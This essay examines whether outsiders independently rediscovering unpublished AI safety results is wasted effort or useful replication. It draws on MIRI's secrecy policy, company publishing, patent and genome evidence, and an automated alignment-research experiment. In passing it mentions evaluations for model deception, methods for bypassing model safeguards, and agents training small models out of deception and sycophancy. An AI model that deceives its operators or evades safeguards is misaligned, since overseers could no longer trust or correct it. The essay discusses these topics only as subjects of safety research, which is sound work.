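# Is independent rediscovery of withheld AI safety results waste or useful replication?

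## What is withheld and what counts as rediscovering it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because it pursues aims its makers never intended. Companies, universities and nonprofits all do this research, and they don't share everything they find. An outsider working on the same problem may later reach the same finding without knowing that anybody already has it. People disagree about whether this second effort is a waste. Some say it is, because the answer already existed and the outsider could have spent the time on something else. Others argue that an independent finding tests the first one, that it tends to bring a different account of the same thing, and that researchers learn their trade by finding things out. Some also claim that the hidden results were seldom worth much to begin with.

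AI safety research produces several kinds of result. Some are training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it further. Others are tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or deceive its operators. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by the parts of the network that produce it. Theorists work on questions such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved, the subject of "logical induction", a theory from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. A good deal of work ends in a negative result, meaning that the approach does not work or the expected effect is absent.

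### Why results stay inside

A withheld result is a finding, positive or negative, that its discoverers have not shared with outside researchers, either by choice or because nobody got round to writing it up. Results are commonly withheld for four reasons.

One reason to withhold a result is information hazard, the risk of harm from spreading true information. In AI safety, the usual worry is that an insight into making a system safe might also help somebody make it more capable. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), a LessWrong forum post that gathers much of the available testimony, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers meant it as a safety technique, but it made chatbots possible, and the profits from chatbots led to more work on capabilities. People still disagree about whether publishing it did more good than harm. Other results are hazardous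 more directly, such as a working method for bypassing the safeguards of a model already on the market, which is useful to anyone with bad intentions. The researcher Alex Turner has also raised the possibility that published descriptions of misbehaving AI enter the training data of later models and teach them to misbehave, though he doubts that self-censorship would make much difference among trillions of other words.

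Companies may also withhold safety results for commercial and reputational reasons. A company that can call itself the only safe supplier loses that advantage once competitors can copy its methods. If regulation tightens, a company with unpublished safety techniques can comply sooner than its rivals. If a technique works but costs too much to deploy, publishing it may lead people to ask why the company does not use it. Publishing a problem without a solution also looks bad. These are mostly conjectures about incentives, and a commenter on the post objected to one of them, arguing that customers will pay for a model that does not embarrass them, but the risk of a global catastrophe falls on everybody, so no single customer has much reason to reward a supplier for reducing it. The commercial motive should therefore be strongest for research on everyday failures. The best evidence for this motive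 comes from another industry. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people at self-driving car companies about why the companies kept crash data to themselves, and interviewees described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. But these companies must show that a car is safe before they can put it on the road. Developers of language models have no such requirement, so their commercial motive for secrecy may be weaker.

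The remaining reasons for withholding results are more mundane. Writing a result up to publishable standard takes weeks that a team could spend on the next result. Researchers also often see a result as only a small improvement on somebody else's published method, so they never consider writing a paper about it, even when many such improvements together would matter. *On closed-door AI safety research* attributes most unpublished safety work to benign causes like these, but admits that this is partly guesswork. If the guess is right, the typical withheld result is unpublished because nobody had time to write it up, and an outsider who rediscovers and publishes it does not undermine any precautions.

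### MIRI's policy of 2018

MIRI provides the best-documented case of deliberate withholding. In November 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific expected safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported at the time that no prominent AI research organisation had done this before.

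Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave five reasons for the policy. First, the institute was in a hurry. Second, its ideas were half-formed. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of intuition about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to a few equations, and said most scientists could safely wait for the equations. Third, researchers would get further if they did not stop to explain themselves to a wide audience. Fourth, they would think more freely if they did not have to worry that an insight might help someone build more powerful AI. Fifth, they could share an idea with colleagues without first judging that danger, because MIRI would judge it before making the idea public.

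Soares used two comparisons to explain the danger. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding error, makes computation more trustworthy but no faster, so its discoverer can publish it without worry. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to how people discovered machine learning, although nobody could have built an image classifier from it alone. Soares could not tell in advance which one MIRI's work would resemble, and concluded that releases should wait, possibly for a very long time.

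The evidence that secrecy freed people's thinking was thin. Researchers who had attended closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would get out, reported that their brainstorming ranged more widely. MIRI offered only these self-reports, with no comparison of what people produced in open and closed conditions. A large share of its case for withholding research was unrelated to danger and rested on the effort of explaining the ideas and the belief that outsiders would get little from them as they stood. Commercial interest was not part of the case.

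Soares expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and raise funds, get less feedback, give less help to researchers elsewhere, and have the overhead of keeping secrets. He also conceded that the longer MIRI withheld a result, the more likely someone else was to find it, and he considered the time spent on that duplicated effort wasted. MIRI, whose new research programme later failed, therefore regarded rediscovery as waste and accepted it as a consequence of withholding results.

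### What the companies publish

The large AI companies have not published an equally full policy statement, so outsiders rely on staff, former staff and the press.

OpenAI's public position on publishing has shifted. Its charter, which Axios quoted in 2018, predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. In *Our approach to alignment research*, from August 2022, the company said it wanted every developer of artificial general intelligence to use the world's best alignment techniques, which would be difficult if those techniques were secret. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied that most of its research on existential risk is published. Both can be right, because French-Owen had seen more work on practical matters such as hate speech, self-harm and malicious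 prompts. Gao added that he is unusually willing to ignore pressure, and Steven Adler, who had left the company, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to existential risk. *On closed-door AI safety research*, which collects these exchanges, also cites a former policy researcher who said that approval to publish became harder to get, especially for work that described a problem without a solution.

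The firmest evidence of unpublished safety work came from OpenAI itself. On 1 December 2025 it opened an alignment research blog, and in the first post, *Hello World*, it promised work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published" because it was too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper. In *Announcing* (2025), a note on the launch, OpenAI's Naomi Bashkansky describes finding more safety research inside the company than she had expected when she joined that January, much of it too short or informal for the company's main blog. A company announcing a new blog will naturally give the more innocent explanation for not having published earlier. Still, the announcement confirms that a stock of unpublished work existed, and it fits the view that the effort of writing up explains a lot of it.

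At Google DeepMind the restrictions seem more deliberate. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a requirement that authors convince several members of staff before publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says their sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the researchers said the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. This bears on safety, but the Financial Times report concerned AI research in general and doesn't show how much safety research the rules affected. In the discussion under Bashkansky's note, a member of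 DeepMind's team wrote that the team mostly posts its informal safety work straight to public forums.

The testimony about Anthropic is the most favourable but also the least substantial. A prominent member of staff said in late 2023 that the company published safety research, though not all of it, even when this hurt it commercially. In 2025 another senior researcher called colleagues "generally very free to publish things" and said that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort. Both spoke privately to the LessWrong post's author, who does not name them.

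The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade AI companies, counts each company's published technical work relevant to extreme risks.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |

DeepMind's decline from 13 to 9 may not reflect the tightening that the Financial Times described, because it began before that report, and seven works in five months is a faster pace than in any of the three full years. The list's compiler also changed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the site AI Lab Watch, compiled it up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute extended it from there. More important, the list counts only published work. A company could double its publications while publishing half as large a share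 of its findings, and the table would show only the doubling.

### Rediscovery, replication and concurrent discovery

In the same 2018 announcement, Soares said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem. Roughly, the problem is how a system that acts only on what it can prove could trust a successor that reasons the same way. He wrote in a footnote that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", because he was not putting much time into papers.

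Suppose a mathematician who has never heard of Soares's solution solves the problem three years later, while his is still unpublished. That is rediscovery, because she has reached a result that someone else already holds without having learned it from them. If Soares instead publishes his solution and she works through the argument again to check it, that is replication, a deliberate repeat of a known study. If they both reach the solution in the same spring and write it up as soon as they can, that is concurrent discovery, in which neither has withheld the result as a policy. Historians have many examples of concurrent discovery. These are useful evidence about how two people come to the same idea, but much poorer evidence about secrecy, because no result was being withheld while the second person worked.

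Rediscovery is harder to identify than the definition suggests. A mathematician who had read Soares's footnote would know that the problem has a solution, which is a real hint. Companies may get such hints from one another constantly. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", so some apparent rediscoveries at neighbouring laboratories may come partly from conversations between their staff.

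How well a rediscovery tests a result depends on independence, the degree to which the two findings could go wrong for different reasons. Two teams that have never spoken can still produce findings with little independence. If both run the same flawed test on the same model, both will get the same wrong answer, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Shared data, methods and assumptions also reduce independence.

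### Compared with what?

Whether the mathematician wasted her time depends on the baseline, meaning the alternative we compare her work with. Suppose the work took her six months and she published it.

If Soares's solution would otherwise have stayed hidden, her six months gave the world a solution it would not have had. They were badly spent only if she could have done something more valuable with the time. If Soares would otherwise have published in 2018, she could have read his paper in a week and spent the rest of the half-year on another problem. In that case, her work added only a check on his argument, perhaps a different route to the solution, and whatever she learned on the way. The comparison is most demanding if Soares would have published and somebody would then have spent a month deliberately checking the proof. Most of the checking would then have been done too, in far less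 time. Her work would add only what a replicator could not supply, mainly the independence of someone who never saw the original and so could not have been misled by it.

The same six months can therefore be both useful and wasted. *On closed-door AI safety research* counts duplicated research as wasted effort in its main text, but a footnote says that repeating a company's hidden work in the open, with a different experimental set-up, is good science and may validate what the company found. The two remarks do not conflict, because they answer different people's questions. The mathematician cannot publish Soares's proof for him, so the hidden baseline is the relevant one for her. MIRI could have published, so the published baseline is the right one for judging its policy. A funder who could pay for both disclosure and checking should use the third baseline. On this reading, people who call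 rediscovery wasteful are usually complaining about the withholding.

Rediscovery is not always better than the result staying hidden, though. If the second finder is another company that also keeps quiet, the public learns nothing, and the only benefit comes from what that company does with its own models. Private sharing between laboratories could have achieved the same benefit with less work. And if the result really was an information hazard, rediscovering and publishing it causes the harm that the first holder was trying to prevent. The world would then have been better off if the second finder had spent the six months on something else.

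### The pairs that come to light

Measuring how often rediscoveries confirm, correct or merely repeat withheld results would require many pairs of withheld and later results. But outsiders can identify a pair only if the first holder discloses having the earlier result. If Soares had not mentioned his solution in passing, a later solver's paper would have looked like an ordinary first discovery. Even with the mention, outsiders cannot compare the two proofs while one of them is private.

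The known pairs are therefore a selected sample, and probably a skewed one. An organisation has a good reason to disclose an old result when somebody else has just become famous for it, but much less reason to disclose that a result it withheld was wrong or trivial. Known pairs are thus likely to exaggerate how often withheld results were correct and how much they mattered. They may also make independent checks look less useful than they are, since the errors that a second finding would have exposed are the least likely to become public.

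When MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it "generates data for the community" about the consequences. Much of that data is itself private by default, so the evidence on rediscovery has to come largely from fields with older archives, such as cryptography and medicine, where more of the records are public.

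## The view that duplicated effort is lost effort

Few people do AI safety research, and they have more questions than they can get through. A researcher who spends a year finding something that another group already knows could have spent it on a different question. In the LessWrong post on closed-door research, the author worries that teams at the large companies "waste time, money, and compute on work that's being duplicated in many places". The author adds that some people would welcome the resulting slowdown in research that makes AI more capable, but that it is highly undesirable in safety work.

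Another LessWrong contributor complained in 2022 that MIRI had not explained its failures. For years MIRI had been the default place to take an idea about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had called some of its papers failures, but as far as the contributor knew, nobody at MIRI had published a detailed account of what went wrong. As a result, the contributor wrote, "nobody else can double-check that or learn from MIRI's mistakes".

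Researchers probably repeat failures more often than successes. A method that works tends to appear eventually in a product or a talk, whereas an abandoned approach leaves no public record, so each newcomer who finds it attractive may try it again. The same contributor also suspected that people may keep unusual ideas to themselves because they imagine that MIRI has already tried them and failed in private. This duplicates no work, but an idea that might have worked goes untried.

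### The cost of finding it four times

Suppose one group needs 12 researcher-months to find a result and two more to write it up, and another group can learn it from the write-up in one. If four groups each find the result alone, they spend 48 researcher-months. If the first group to find it publishes and the other three learn it from the write-up, the total is 12 + 2 + 3 = 17. Adding a deliberate replication that takes four researcher-months brings the total to 21, so the groups get the result and a check on it for less than half the work of four separate discoveries.

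The numbers are invented, and they assume that the other three groups would certainly have gone after the same result. Usually nobody knows that. Let *p* be the probability that any one of them would have done so. Without disclosure, the expected cost is 12 + 36*p* researcher-months. With disclosure it is 14 + 3*p*, because a group that would have spent 12 months searching now spends one month reading. Disclosure therefore saves 33*p* − 2, which is positive once *p* exceeds about 0.06. With the replication included, *p* has to exceed 0.18. More generally, publishing saves time if

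(number of other groups) × *p* × (cost of finding − cost of learning) > cost of writing up.

So even a small chance that somebody else will repeat the work is enough to justify two months of writing. But one group does the writing and others save the time. A group that counts only its own output will never publish, whatever *p* is. A group that cares about the whole field might still decline to publish if it places little value on what others would do with the time saved. If MIRI valued a month of outsiders' work at a fifth of a month of its own, *p* would have to exceed 0.3. This may explain how Nate Soares could regard duplicated effort as wasted and still adopt a policy that made more of it likely.

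The calculation leaves out the value of a second finding as a test of the first, and anything the later groups learned by searching. It also leaves out information hazards. If publication did harm equivalent to more than 31 researcher-months of work, withholding would be better even if all three groups were certain to repeat the search. Other omissions strengthen the case for publishing. Some groups would search for 12 months and not find the result. Others would have built on it, and can't while it stays hidden. People outside research may also suffer, as patients have when drug companies withheld trial results.

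The calculation also assumes that one month of reading replaces twelve months of searching. That seems reasonable for a proof or a piece of working code, but it may be quite wrong for the half-formed intuitions that Soares compared to Faraday's notebooks. If learning took six months instead of one, disclosure would bring the total for four groups to 32 months. That is still well under 48, but the saving is much smaller.

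### Work left undone before a deadline

How bad it is to lose 31 researcher-months depends on the value of the best other work those people could have done. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, written at Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say that human researchers are the bottleneck on alignment progress and that there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If they are right, and the next project is about as good as the duplicated one, those 31 months would have produced roughly two and a half more results of the same size. Someone who thinks most safety research achieves little should be less troubled by duplication, because they would expect the displaced work to achieve little too.

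Many people in the field also believe they are working to a deadline. According to the closed-door post, there "might be very little time" to steer the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) toward a good outcome. If there is a deadline, the delay caused by duplicated work means some results will come too late to matter.

Suppose four researchers have three years left, or 144 researcher-months in all, and a list of problems that each take one person 12 months. If they work in secret and all go down the list in the same order, each solves the same three problems and the field has three answers. If they divide the list and publish, each answer takes 17 researcher-months, including the time the other three spend reading it, and they reach eight answers in just under three years. The secretive researchers would need eight years to reach eight answers,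 so they run out of time before the last five answers.

This is the worst case, since real research groups don't all choose the same problems. But the argument still applies if only some of their work overlaps, which is likely because researchers have similar training and similar ideas about which problems matter.

But a deadline can also be a reason to withhold results. Hurry was one of Soares's reasons for doing so, and two months of writing is a real delay for a group that believes it is closest to the solution. Shortage of time strengthens the case against duplication, but it also strengthens the case for some independent rediscovery, because an undetected mistake does more harm when nobody will be able to correct it later.

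### When patents became public sooner

Nobody has measured how much duplication secrecy causes in AI safety. The best measurements of secrecy's effect on duplication come from a change in American patent law. Inventors could once keep a US patent application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, the office publishes applications filed from 29 November 2000 onward after 18 months, unless the inventor seeks no protection abroad and opts out. In its report on the bill, Congress complained that American researchers could not learn what foreign competitors were working on, which caused "duplicative research and wasted developmental expenditures".

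Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, tested whether the law reduced duplication. When a patent examiner rejects a claim in a new application as obvious or not new, they have to name the earlier patent that blocks it. The researchers used American and European patent office records to count how often each patent blocked later claims. They then compared patents from before and after the change in three ways.

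| Comparison | Fall in claims blocked by US examiners | Fall in claims blocked by European examiners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US-only patents filed in the month before the law took effect and the month after | 9.9% to 13.3% | 5.4% to 10.2% |
| US applications and European applications for the same invention | not available | 7.2% to 7.3% |
| US-only patents and US patents with foreign counterparts | 3.7% to 4.5% | 2.9% to 4.0% |

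(Their headline range goes up to 14.3%, which is the 13.3% estimate before conversion from logarithms.) The comparison around the cut-off date is the most persuasive, because an invention filed in early November 2000 should not differ much from one filed in early December. The smaller figures in the last row probably understate the effect, since the law also sped up American publication of the patents in the comparison group. As a check, Lück and colleagues matched patents whose inventors had opted out of early publication to similar patents from before the law. They found no significant change in blocked claims, as one would expect if publication was the cause.

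However, Lück and colleagues measured duplicated patent claims, and by the time an examiner rejects a claim, the inventor has already done the research. Inventors may have read the earlier applications and changed direction, or their lawyers may have read them and drafted more carefully. Applications were also abandoned less often than before, which suggests that something beyond drafting changed, but the study can't separate the two explanations. Lück and colleagues estimate that the patent system saved perhaps five million hours of professional time over nine years if research itself did not change, and that the savings could run to billions of dollars a year if companies redirected the duplicated research. They call these estimates speculative, and they saw no fall in research spending. The lack of a fall needn't count against the waste argument, because its proponents want researchers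 to do different work with the same money.

There is some evidence that inventors did move. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) compared 316,563 US patents filed between 1998 and 2003 with their European "twins", applications for the same inventions in Europe, where 18-month publication was already the rule. After the change, the US patents gained 14.7% more citations over ten years relative to their twins, and the first few citations arrived 25% to 29% sooner. They measured overlap by comparing each patent's profile across 7,154 technical categories with the profiles of later patents in the same area. Overlap between very similar patents fell by 2.1%, while overlap at the middle of the range rose by 12%. Close competitors seem to have moved apart, and more distant inventors to have picked up ideas they would otherwise have missed.

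Hegde and colleagues also found that inventors abandoned up to 5.2% fewer applications. This estimate is weaker because it compares American applications before and after the law without the European twins, so the collapse of the dot-com boom could account for some of it. Their result on research spending is perhaps more relevant to AI companies. Firms whose patents came out about 16 months sooner because of the law raised their research spending by 4% relative to less affected firms, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose early publication, which they thought would harm inventors and stifle invention. The journal version (Hegde and colleagues, 2023) attributes this result to publicly listed firms and says patents came out about a year and a half sooner on average, whereas the working paper said two years.

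These effects are all in the direction the waste argument predicts, but they are modest. Publishing a year and a half or two years sooner prevented about one duplicate claim in ten. The four-group calculation assumed that publication prevents every duplicate. If it prevented only one in ten, the expected saving would shrink to 3.3*p* − 2, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.61.

That would be too pessimistic for AI safety. The patent law brought forward publications that would mostly have appeared anyway, whereas a withheld safety result may never be published. Safety researchers also routinely read each other's papers and forum posts, while scholars disagree about whether inventors learn much from patents. On the other hand, an inventor has a strong reason to avoid work that someone else has patented, because he can't sell what it produces. A safety researcher who repeats a published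 result loses no legal right to use it, and may therefore be less careful to avoid repetition. Patents also cover only inventions that somebody thought worth protecting, so they provide no evidence about the unreported failures that troubled MIRI's critic.

### The genes that Celera held

Withholding a result leads others to duplicate the work, and it also keeps them from building on it. The best evidence for the second harm comes from the human genome.

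Two teams competed to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and put its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, began in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. For genes that only Celera had sequenced, the company charged substantial fees for its data and required firms to negotiate a licence for any commercial discovery. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of them.

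Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, followed 1,682 such genes. By 2009 they had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and 3% were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%. Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also tracked the same genes before and after the restriction ended, and compared genes that Celera had held for different lengths of time. These methods produced similar results. The restriction reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, even though it lasted at most two years and everybody knew it would end.

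Anyone could look at Celera's data on the company's website or order a free DVD, so Williams measured the effect of restrictions on use, not of secrecy. Secrecy might well hold outsiders back more. Companies with unpublished safety work might also point out that Celera may have entered the race only because it expected to charge for the data. Its entry seems to have hurried the public project, which moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and Williams does not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera. Similarly, a rule that forced AI companies to publish all their safety research might lead them to do less of it, or to describe more of it as something else.

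The case counts against the view that a second effort is always waste. The public project resequenced every gene in Celera's draft at public expense. Its scientists knew that Celera had the data, so this was duplication rather than rediscovery in the strict sense. Because Celera would not put its data in the public domain, repeating the work had some value: it made the genes public. Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have served society better than Celera's restrictions, for instance if a public body had paid Celera to give them up. That would have avoided both the restrictions and the need to repeat the work.

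### Sharing without publishing

Instead of publishing their results or keeping them secret, groups could share them privately with each other. If this worked, it would avoid much of the duplication while keeping hazardous results away from people who might misuse them. Companies might also approve this more easily than publication, because executives who fear headlines about a misbehaving model may be willing to let a rival's safety team read the same findings in confidence.

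The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most advanced models, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. The closed-door post urged readers to support the Forum, but its author backed off after a commenter pointed out that some industry groups have real power and others exist for good publicity. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how it will be enforced or how much safety research members share under it.

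Even a perfect agreement would help only its members. Suppose that two of the four groups in the earlier example belong to such a body and two do not. The members would together spend 12 + 2 + 1 researcher-months and the outsiders 12 each, for a total of 39, which is less than 48 but far more than 17. Independent researchers and academics, who have the least access to what companies know, would keep repeating work.

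A trusted intermediary could reach more people. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous researcher porby, proposed a hub where anybody could submit work or questions but only approved people could read them. One of porby's imagined users wants to start a project that touches on AI capabilities and needs to know whether somebody has already done it, but can't ask in public without drawing attention to the idea. A well-informed reader at the hub could answer without describing the earlier work, and just hearing that somebody tried it and it failed might save the user most of a year.

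Porby then asked around a dozen people in the field about the idea. They thought it might help if it were widely adopted, but it did not solve a problem any of them was having, and there were "zero enthusiastic takers" for the job of coordinating. Porby also expected that people in large organisations would put into the hub only what they would publish openly. Recognising duplicated work across the whole field would take a trusted and experienced researcher, who would have to give up time for their own research. One commenter replied that Porby had asked the wrong question, since duplication is a problem for the field collectively and an individual may hardly notice it. This is a fair point, but the hub would still need a coordinator.

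Outsiders may soon see more of what companies know. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who worked inside several companies might notice two teams repeating each other's work. But the pledges concern oversight, and confidentiality might prevent the evaluator from mentioning the duplication.

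### If AI makes the second search cheap

All of this assumes that finding a result is expensive. If AI systems can do safety research for a few dollars an hour, rediscovering a withheld result might cost less than persuading a company to release it. In the four-group example, suppose finding the result took one month instead of twelve, while writing it up still took two and learning it still took one. Publication would then never save time, whatever the value of *p*.

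*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides the most relevant evidence. It reports an experiment in which research agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, compliance with harmful requests and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on each problem. For each attempt, an agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and posted the result to a forum the other agents could read. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or using the test data.

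Each method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues warn that this was not a fair contest, because the 28 humans had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150 noisy attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

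Still, running Claude cost about $4 an hour in computing for each agent, while Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips that trained the models. A year of a researcher's time at $150 an hour would cost nearly $290,000.

But the study did not test rediscovery, since nobody hid a known method and asked the agents to find it. The agents mostly used published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When they removed the forum where the agents read each other's results, it fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so they only suggest that the search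 needed few resources partly because earlier researchers had published their work and the agents shared everything with one another.

Another experiment is closer to the case of a company with an unpublished method. Chen and colleagues gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Without reconstructing Anthropic's procedure, it had found a much smaller recipe that did almost as well on an automated audit of the ten problems, although it had been working to improve results on that same audit. An outsider may therefore not need to rediscover a hidden method to get its benefit, but it is unknown whether the smaller recipe does as well on everything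 the audit leaves out.

AI may also lower the cost of writing up and reading results, not just the cost of finding them. The agents in this study wrote up every method before they tested it, and other agents read the results at once. If all three costs fall by the same proportion, the break-even value of *p* stays at 0.06. Duplication would waste less money in total, but publishing would be just as worthwhile relative to its cost.

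The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which includes "well-characterized", is more accurate because the agents need a benchmark to improve on. Sometimes a company withholds the discovery that a model misbehaves in a way nobody had thought to test for, and the agents would then have no score to work towards. Theoretical research like MIRI's has no such score either. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on tasks people find hard to judge, automated research could look compelling but contain serious errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. For such results, AI might shorten the twelve months of searching but leave people with a much longer job of checking.

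## The view that a second, independent finding tests the first

On this view, an outsider who unknowingly repeats a company's withheld work is also checking it. Researchers make mistakes that are hard for them to notice. A model may pass a safety test only because the test was easy, or a training method may work only on the model its inventors tried. If somebody who has never heard of the work reaches the same result with different models and data, a single mistake is unlikely to explain both findings.

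According to the footnote in the closed-door post, such repetition is good science, and outsiders' experiments may show whether a result carries over to other models. The footnote adds that outsiders publish, so every company can use what they find. The original discoverers could have provided that benefit by publishing their own work, but checking whether the result carries over requires a second finding.

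### Merton on repeated discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton made the best-known general case that scientists repeat one another's discoveries and that science is no worse for it. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed to thousands of similar discoveries by scientists working independently, some nearly simultaneous and others rediscoveries made years later. In a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he even claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

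Merton thought that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. He also thought the repetition was useful, because a discovery that several people make is more likely to enter general use than one that depends on a single person. *How common is independent discovery?*, an essay on the evidence, describes this as built-in redundancy, since somebody else would have come up with relativity if Einstein had died in childhood. This redundancy matters more when results are secret, because rediscovery may be the only way to recover an unpublished result if the company closes or the few people who understood it leave.

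Evidence on how often discoveries repeat is weaker than Merton's confidence suggests. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed nearly 150 examples in 1922, but as the essay points out, such a list shows only that repetition is possible. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference, meaning roughly that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. They concluded that breakthroughs tend to be made independently more than once, which supports Merton, although a few discoveries had far more finders than his statistical model predicts. Two papers can displace the same reference without reporting the same finding, so this method may overcount repeated discoveries.

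Merton's explanation also weakens the case for treating repeated discovery as a test, because people with the same knowledge and tools may make the same mistakes. A small calculation shows how quickly shared mistakes reduce the value of their agreement.

### What a second positive result is worth

Suppose a safety method has an even chance of working, and a test of it comes out positive 80% of the time if it works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a positive result multiplies the odds that the method works by 0.8/0.2 = 4, from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. A second, independent positive result multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94.

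Suppose instead that half the time the second test repeats the first one's result, perhaps because both teams used the same flawed data. After a positive first test, the second will be positive with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the method works, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it doesn't. The second positive therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, to 6:1, a probability of 0.86. It would take four extra positives like this to raise the odds more than one independent positive does.

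Unlike agreement, disagreement can only come from the cases in which the second test was independent, because a test that merely repeats the first can't contradict it. Teams with shared flaws will therefore contradict each other less often (16% of the time after a first positive, compared with 32% for independent teams). But when the second result is negative, it divides the odds by four, just as it would if the teams were independent, and brings the probability back to 0.50.

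These figures assume that somebody can see both results. If a company withholds the first one, outsiders have only their own.

| Company's hidden result | Outsiders' result | Probability on outsiders' evidence | Probability on all the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.20 | 0.06 |

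Only the company can work out the last column, because it can read the outsiders' paper and they can't read its files. Suppose other developers will adopt a method only if they are at least 90% sure that it works. When both results are positive, the combined evidence would justify adoption, but nobody outside the company knows that. When the outsiders' result is positive and the company's is negative, outsiders put the probability that the method works at 0.80, but the full evidence supports only 0.50. The two results disagree 32% of the time, and in those cases outsiders are much too confident, either that the method works or that it doesn't.

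Rediscovery does test the first finding in these cases, but the benefit goes to the company. The public gets some of it if the company then deploys the method more carefully or drops it, and gets the rest only if the company discloses its own result.

A published rediscovery is also weaker evidence than it looks if outsiders don't publish their own failures. Suppose five groups test a method and only those that get positive results publish. At least one group will get a positive result about 67% of the time even if the method doesn't work, and nearly always if it does. Someone who sees a positive paper and knows that failures go unpublished, but can't tell how many of the five groups succeeded, should put the probability that the method works at about 0.60.

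### Inoculation prompting, found twice

In October 2025 two groups published the same AI safety technique on the same day. Their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, explains that they had learned of each other's work too late for a merger to make sense, so they agreed on a common name and release date. The discoveries were concurrent and neither group withheld a result, but the case shows what a second finding can add when everyone can compare it with the first.

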